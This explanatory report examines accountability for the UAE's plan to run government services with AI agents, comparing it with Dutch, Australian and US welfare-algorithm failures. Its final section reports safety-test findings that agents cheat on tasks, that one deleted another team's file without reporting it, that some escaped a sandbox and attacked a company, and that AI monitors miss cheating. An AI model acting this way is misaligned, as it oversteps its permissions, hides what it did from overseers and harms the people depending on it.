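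It is also unclear whether the call centre would count towards the 50%. The ministry calls its tools generative AI, and Al Gergawi said in May that agentic AI differs fundamentally from generative tools because it carries out chains of tasks on its own. The call centre shouldn't count under his definition, but it might under the "supported by" wording from August.

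## Who answers when an AI agent gets a decision wrong?

Each federal entity is responsible for introducing its own agents, but the government hasn't explained in its public accounts of the project who must review a disputed decision, or who pays if the decision did harm. Its published principles on human oversight aren't binding, and the country's data protection law doesn't cover government bodies.

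### The case against the plan

Soon after the April announcement, Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh called the plan "reckless" in an article published in the Taipei Times. Ramos oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and Stojmenova Duh was Slovenia's minister of digital transformation.

They argue that a caseworker's mistake hurts one person, but an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. They also expect these mistakes to be hard to trace because an agent's steps build on each other. By the time the harm is visible, nobody may be able to tell which step caused it. Suppliers may also withhold details as trade secrets.

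The person affected then has to prove the system wrong, although the state ought to justify its decision. Proving this is hardest for people who are short of time or money, don't speak the language well or can't get a lawyer. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a single mother whose childcare benefits stop because an agent flagged her bank activity, and whose appeal passes from one automated system to another while her rent falls due.

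They also object to judging ministries by how fast they adopt AI, which they call "a vendor's metric". They leave out that Mohammed bin Rashid's list also included quality of implementation. Their objection is still reasonable, because the government hasn't said whether "quality" includes getting decisions right.

The OECD's *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI* (2026) classed the plan as a hazard because it could cause harm but had not yet done so. The database entry is AI-generated and doesn't represent the organisation's official view.

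### The Dutch, Australian and American cases

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh argue that governments have already caused this kind of harm with simpler systems. The court rulings and official inquiries mostly support their account, though some details differ.

By their account, self-learning software in the Netherlands falsely accused about 35,000 families in 2021 of cheating to get childcare benefits, and more than 2,000 children went into state care. The accusations actually came in earlier years, and Mark Rutte's government resigned over them in 2021. The software also only gave applications a risk score, and officials examined the high-scoring ones. Officials came to suspect other families through investigations they had started themselves.

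The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax administration had discriminated by using nationality in its scoring, which supports the paper's central criticism. But a parliamentary inquiry that year also blamed ministers, lawmakers and judges. Officials had made parents repay whole years of benefits over small errors, and the courts had long upheld this, so neither human officials nor the right of appeal protected the families.

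Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion between 2015 and 2019. It used a fixed rule that took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The rule would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had earned nothing, and produce a debt they didn't owe. They would then have to find old payslips to disprove it. A federal judge approved a settlement in 2021, and a royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

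Ramos and Stojmenova Duh report that algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho cut home care by 20 to 50% for people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia. In Arkansas, nurses had previously decided how many hours of care each person received. They still interviewed people under the new system, but a formula turned the answers into hours. A state judge stopped the programme in 2018 because officials hadn't given the public proper notice of the change, without ruling on whether the formula was accurate. In 2016, a federal judge ruled that Idaho's formula for setting each person's care budget was too unreliable to be lawful.

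### What carries over to AI agents

All of these systems produced a score or applied a formula, and none could plan its own next step. An agent might have avoided Robodebt's mistake. If it found a gap in someone's income record, it could have asked the employer for payslips, compared the dates and closed the case.

Agents' mistakes may be harder to find, however. Robodebt applied the same averaging rule to everyone, so once lawyers understood the rule, they could show that it was wrong in every case where income varied. An agent may handle two similar files differently, so an investigator might have to reconstruct how it handled each one.

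If the authority keeps good records, logs from the federal "control tower" should show which documents an agent opened and in what order, so Ramos and Stojmenova Duh go too far when they say the causal trail is "effectively lost". The logs would be less reliable about why the agent refused someone, because a language model's stated reason for a step isn't always what produced it.

The concern about scale applies fully to the UAE's plan. Federal entities will be able to share agents through FedAI, so a fault in one agent could affect people dealing with several authorities.

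### What the government and its supporters reply

The Week, an Indian magazine, gives the fullest version of the reply, writing that agents may carry out and coordinate work while officials set priorities and exercise judgment over "consequential matters". The National's *The UAE is on a journey* (2026), a supportive editorial, adds that the two-year timetable is a chance to find out what works. Introducing agents in stages would limit how many people an early mistake could affect, provided officials study the results of each stage before starting the next.

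These replies have different standing:

| Reply | What supports it | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials keep the consequential decisions | Statements such as "human leads, AI enables" | No, it is a statement of intent |
| A minister or entity head leads each team | The framework that the Cabinet approved in May | Presumably binding on federal entities, but it covers the rollout, not compensation for harm |
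| Agents arrive in stages | A launch plan that the ministerial council reviewed in October | No, the government can change its plan |
| Systems stay on government infrastructure | The Cabinet's approval of FedAI and a 90% hosting target | Partly, since the 90% is a target |

CairoScene's *UAE Government Announces 17 Partners for Federal Agentic AI Platform* (2026) describes running the agents on government-controlled infrastructure. This should help protect people's data, but an agent can still refuse someone it should have approved.

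The promise about consequential decisions is the most important of the four, and it depends on which decisions count as consequential. In August, officials were still laying the groundwork for rules on which tasks an autonomous agent may take on, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026). Reports on the strategy the Cabinet approved in November include no list of decisions reserved for people. The UAE is also developing global principles for agentic AI with the World Economic Forum, as Technical Review Middle East's *Shaping strategy in the Agentic AI era* reports, but these concern strategy and wouldn't by themselves give anyone a right to a review.

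In Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, Aben Pagar, head of digital risk consulting at Konexo, says each AI system needs a designated owner responsible for its performance, risks and compliance for as long as it runs. He also wants decisions to be explainable and, where necessary, open to challenge. A designated owner would know details that a minister answering for a whole ministry's programme might not, such as which version of an agent was running on the day it refused a permit.

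Pagar's job gives him an interest in recommending more governance, but a closed-door roundtable held by ORF Middle East, a think tank, reached similar conclusions. Participants wanted named officials to oversee highly autonomous systems, logs of every AI-enabled decision, independent certification, and legislation before any large-scale rollout. They thought licence renewals and parking were good places to start, but wanted people to remain central to decisions on immigration and welfare. The roundtable's recommendations also called for strong human oversight of taxation.

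The UAE's early choices include two of these areas. One of its first four agents is for tax auditing, and residency is among the first services planned for Mira. Neither conflicts with the roundtable's advice if officials still make the decisions.

### What UAE law provides

The UAE had no comprehensive law on AI in September 2025, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United Arab Emirates* (2025). The guide, which focuses on criminal justice, predates the 50% target, so newer rules may exist.

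The UAE did have several sets of AI principles. Its 2024 AI Charter stresses human oversight to correct errors and bias, and calls for transparency about how AI systems reach decisions. The 2022 AI ethics guidelines go further, recommending that people "make the final decision, with AI in an assisting role", that the key factors behind significant decisions be traceable, and that someone investigate and redress any harm. An agent that refused a residence permit by itself would seem to go against these guidelines. But both documents are voluntary, so the applicant couldn't rely on them as they could on a law.

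The binding 2021 data protection law lets people object to decisions made solely by automated processing (Article 18) and entitles them to information about such decisions (Article 13), but the Oxford Institute reports that it applies only to private entities. A resident could use it if a private company's software rejected their job application, but not if a federal AI agent refused their permit.

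Liability is less clear. The ORF participants thought responsibility could fall on developers, system integrators, government agencies or individual officials, and the roundtable recommended that governments assign it in law. Sumaya Al Hajeri, a fellow of the UAE's National Experts Programme, said in an interview with Alzaabi (2026), *Human oversight, public trust key as AI can now act*, that governments need practical frameworks for deciding who is accountable when an AI system acts. The Cabinet's May framework doesn't settle whether an authority must compensate someone who lost a job over a wrong refusal, or whether the authority could recover the money from its supplier.

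A resident can presumably still complain or appeal through the usual channels. The constitution gives federal courts jurisdiction over administrative disputes between individuals and the federation, which should include disputes over an agent's decision. A court would probably need the agent's records to determine whether the decision was lawful, so the usefulness of an appeal may depend on what the authority logged and whether it has to hand over the log.

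### Who can check the government

The Federal National Council, the UAE's advisory parliament, can question ministers and make recommendations, but it can't force the Cabinet to follow them. In August 2026, for example, one of its committees reported that the country had no clear national framework for using AI tools in official statistics, according to Emarat Al Youm, and called for strict controls before anyone adopted the tools. The federal statistics centre replied that it didn't use generative AI for national statistics and that regulating such tools was outside its remit.

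That finding covers statistics, not permits or taxes. But the council identified a gap in the rules, and a federal body replied, perhaps correctly, that the gap was someone else's responsibility. The same could easily happen with an agent that one entity built, another uses and a private company maintains.

The state audit body, the UAE Accountability Authority, examines federal entities' finances. It is unclear whether it will also test agents' decisions.

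The press is a weaker check. Much of the UAE coverage of the project comes from WAM, the state news agency, while the harshest criticism came from two authors abroad. A 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime also makes spreading false news online an offence. A journalist who had heard about a series of wrongful refusals but couldn't yet prove them would have reason to hesitate before publishing.

### One refused residency renewal

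Ramos and Stojmenova Duh give the hypothetical example of a migrant worker who loses his legal status because a system can't interpret his employer's filings. The federal identity authority already uses AI to speed up residency permits, according to *Agentic AI*, an opinion piece by O'Neill, an executive at the software company ServiceNow. The piece doesn't describe AI refusing anyone.

| Stage | What happens | Must a person be involved? |
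|---|---|---|
| Decision | The agent can't match the employer's filing to the worker's record and refuses the renewal. | Unknown. The voluntary guidelines favour a human decision. |
| Notice | The worker receives a message refusing the permit. | Unknown, as is whether it must mention the agent or the filing. |
| Review | He asks the authority to look again. | Unknown |
| Court | He challenges the refusal. | Yes, a judge |
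| Correction | The authority renews the permit and corrects its records. | Unknown |

A person could help most at the review stage. An official who opened the filing might see that the employer had used an old form, and could approve the renewal in minutes. A second agent running on the same model might misread the form in the same way. For the review to be more than a formality, the official would need the power to overrule the agent and enough time to read the file.

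A court could correct the mistake, but perhaps too late. The worker might lose his job while he waited, and he might not be able to afford a lawyer. If he gave up, the authority might never learn that its agent had made a mistake.

Even a successful appeal would correct only one case. Other employers may have used the same form, and their workers would have received the same refusal. If officials were assigned to look for those workers, the control tower's logs could help find them.

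### How often do agents break the rules?

Cheating is one way an AI agent can go wrong, and AI developers and outside testers have measured how often agents cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A government agent told to clear a backlog might do something similar by refusing the difficult applications.

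The rates vary enormously between models:

| Model or group | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The open-weight results are relevant because FedAI will host open models. The choice of model could matter a great deal, and the government hasn't said which models will handle which services. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal reports an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

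Agents can also escape from a secure environment. In July, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Cheating can be hard to detect, too. The UK's AI Security Institute used another AI model to look for it in agents' records. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. The UAE's control tower could also miss cheating if it relies on AI to audit AI.

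These percentages can't be used as error rates for a government service, because Gray Swan's scenarios aren't a sample of residency applications and a ministry would give its agent different instructions, permissions and checks. An official might also catch a mistake before it affected anyone.

The true error rate could also be higher than the cheating rate, because an agent can follow every instruction and still misread a document. Errors also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it will complete only about 90% of cases without a mistake. Some mistakes would be harmless, such as a misspelt street name, but others would lead to someone being wrongly denied a permit.

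To find the error rate for residency renewals, officials would need to recheck a random sample of real decisions and count wrongful refusals separately from wrongful approvals, since an agent that approved everyone would never wrongly refuse anyone. They couldn't rely on appeals to find the errors, because people who receive a permit by mistake have no reason to complain, and some who are wrongly refused will leave the country without appealing.
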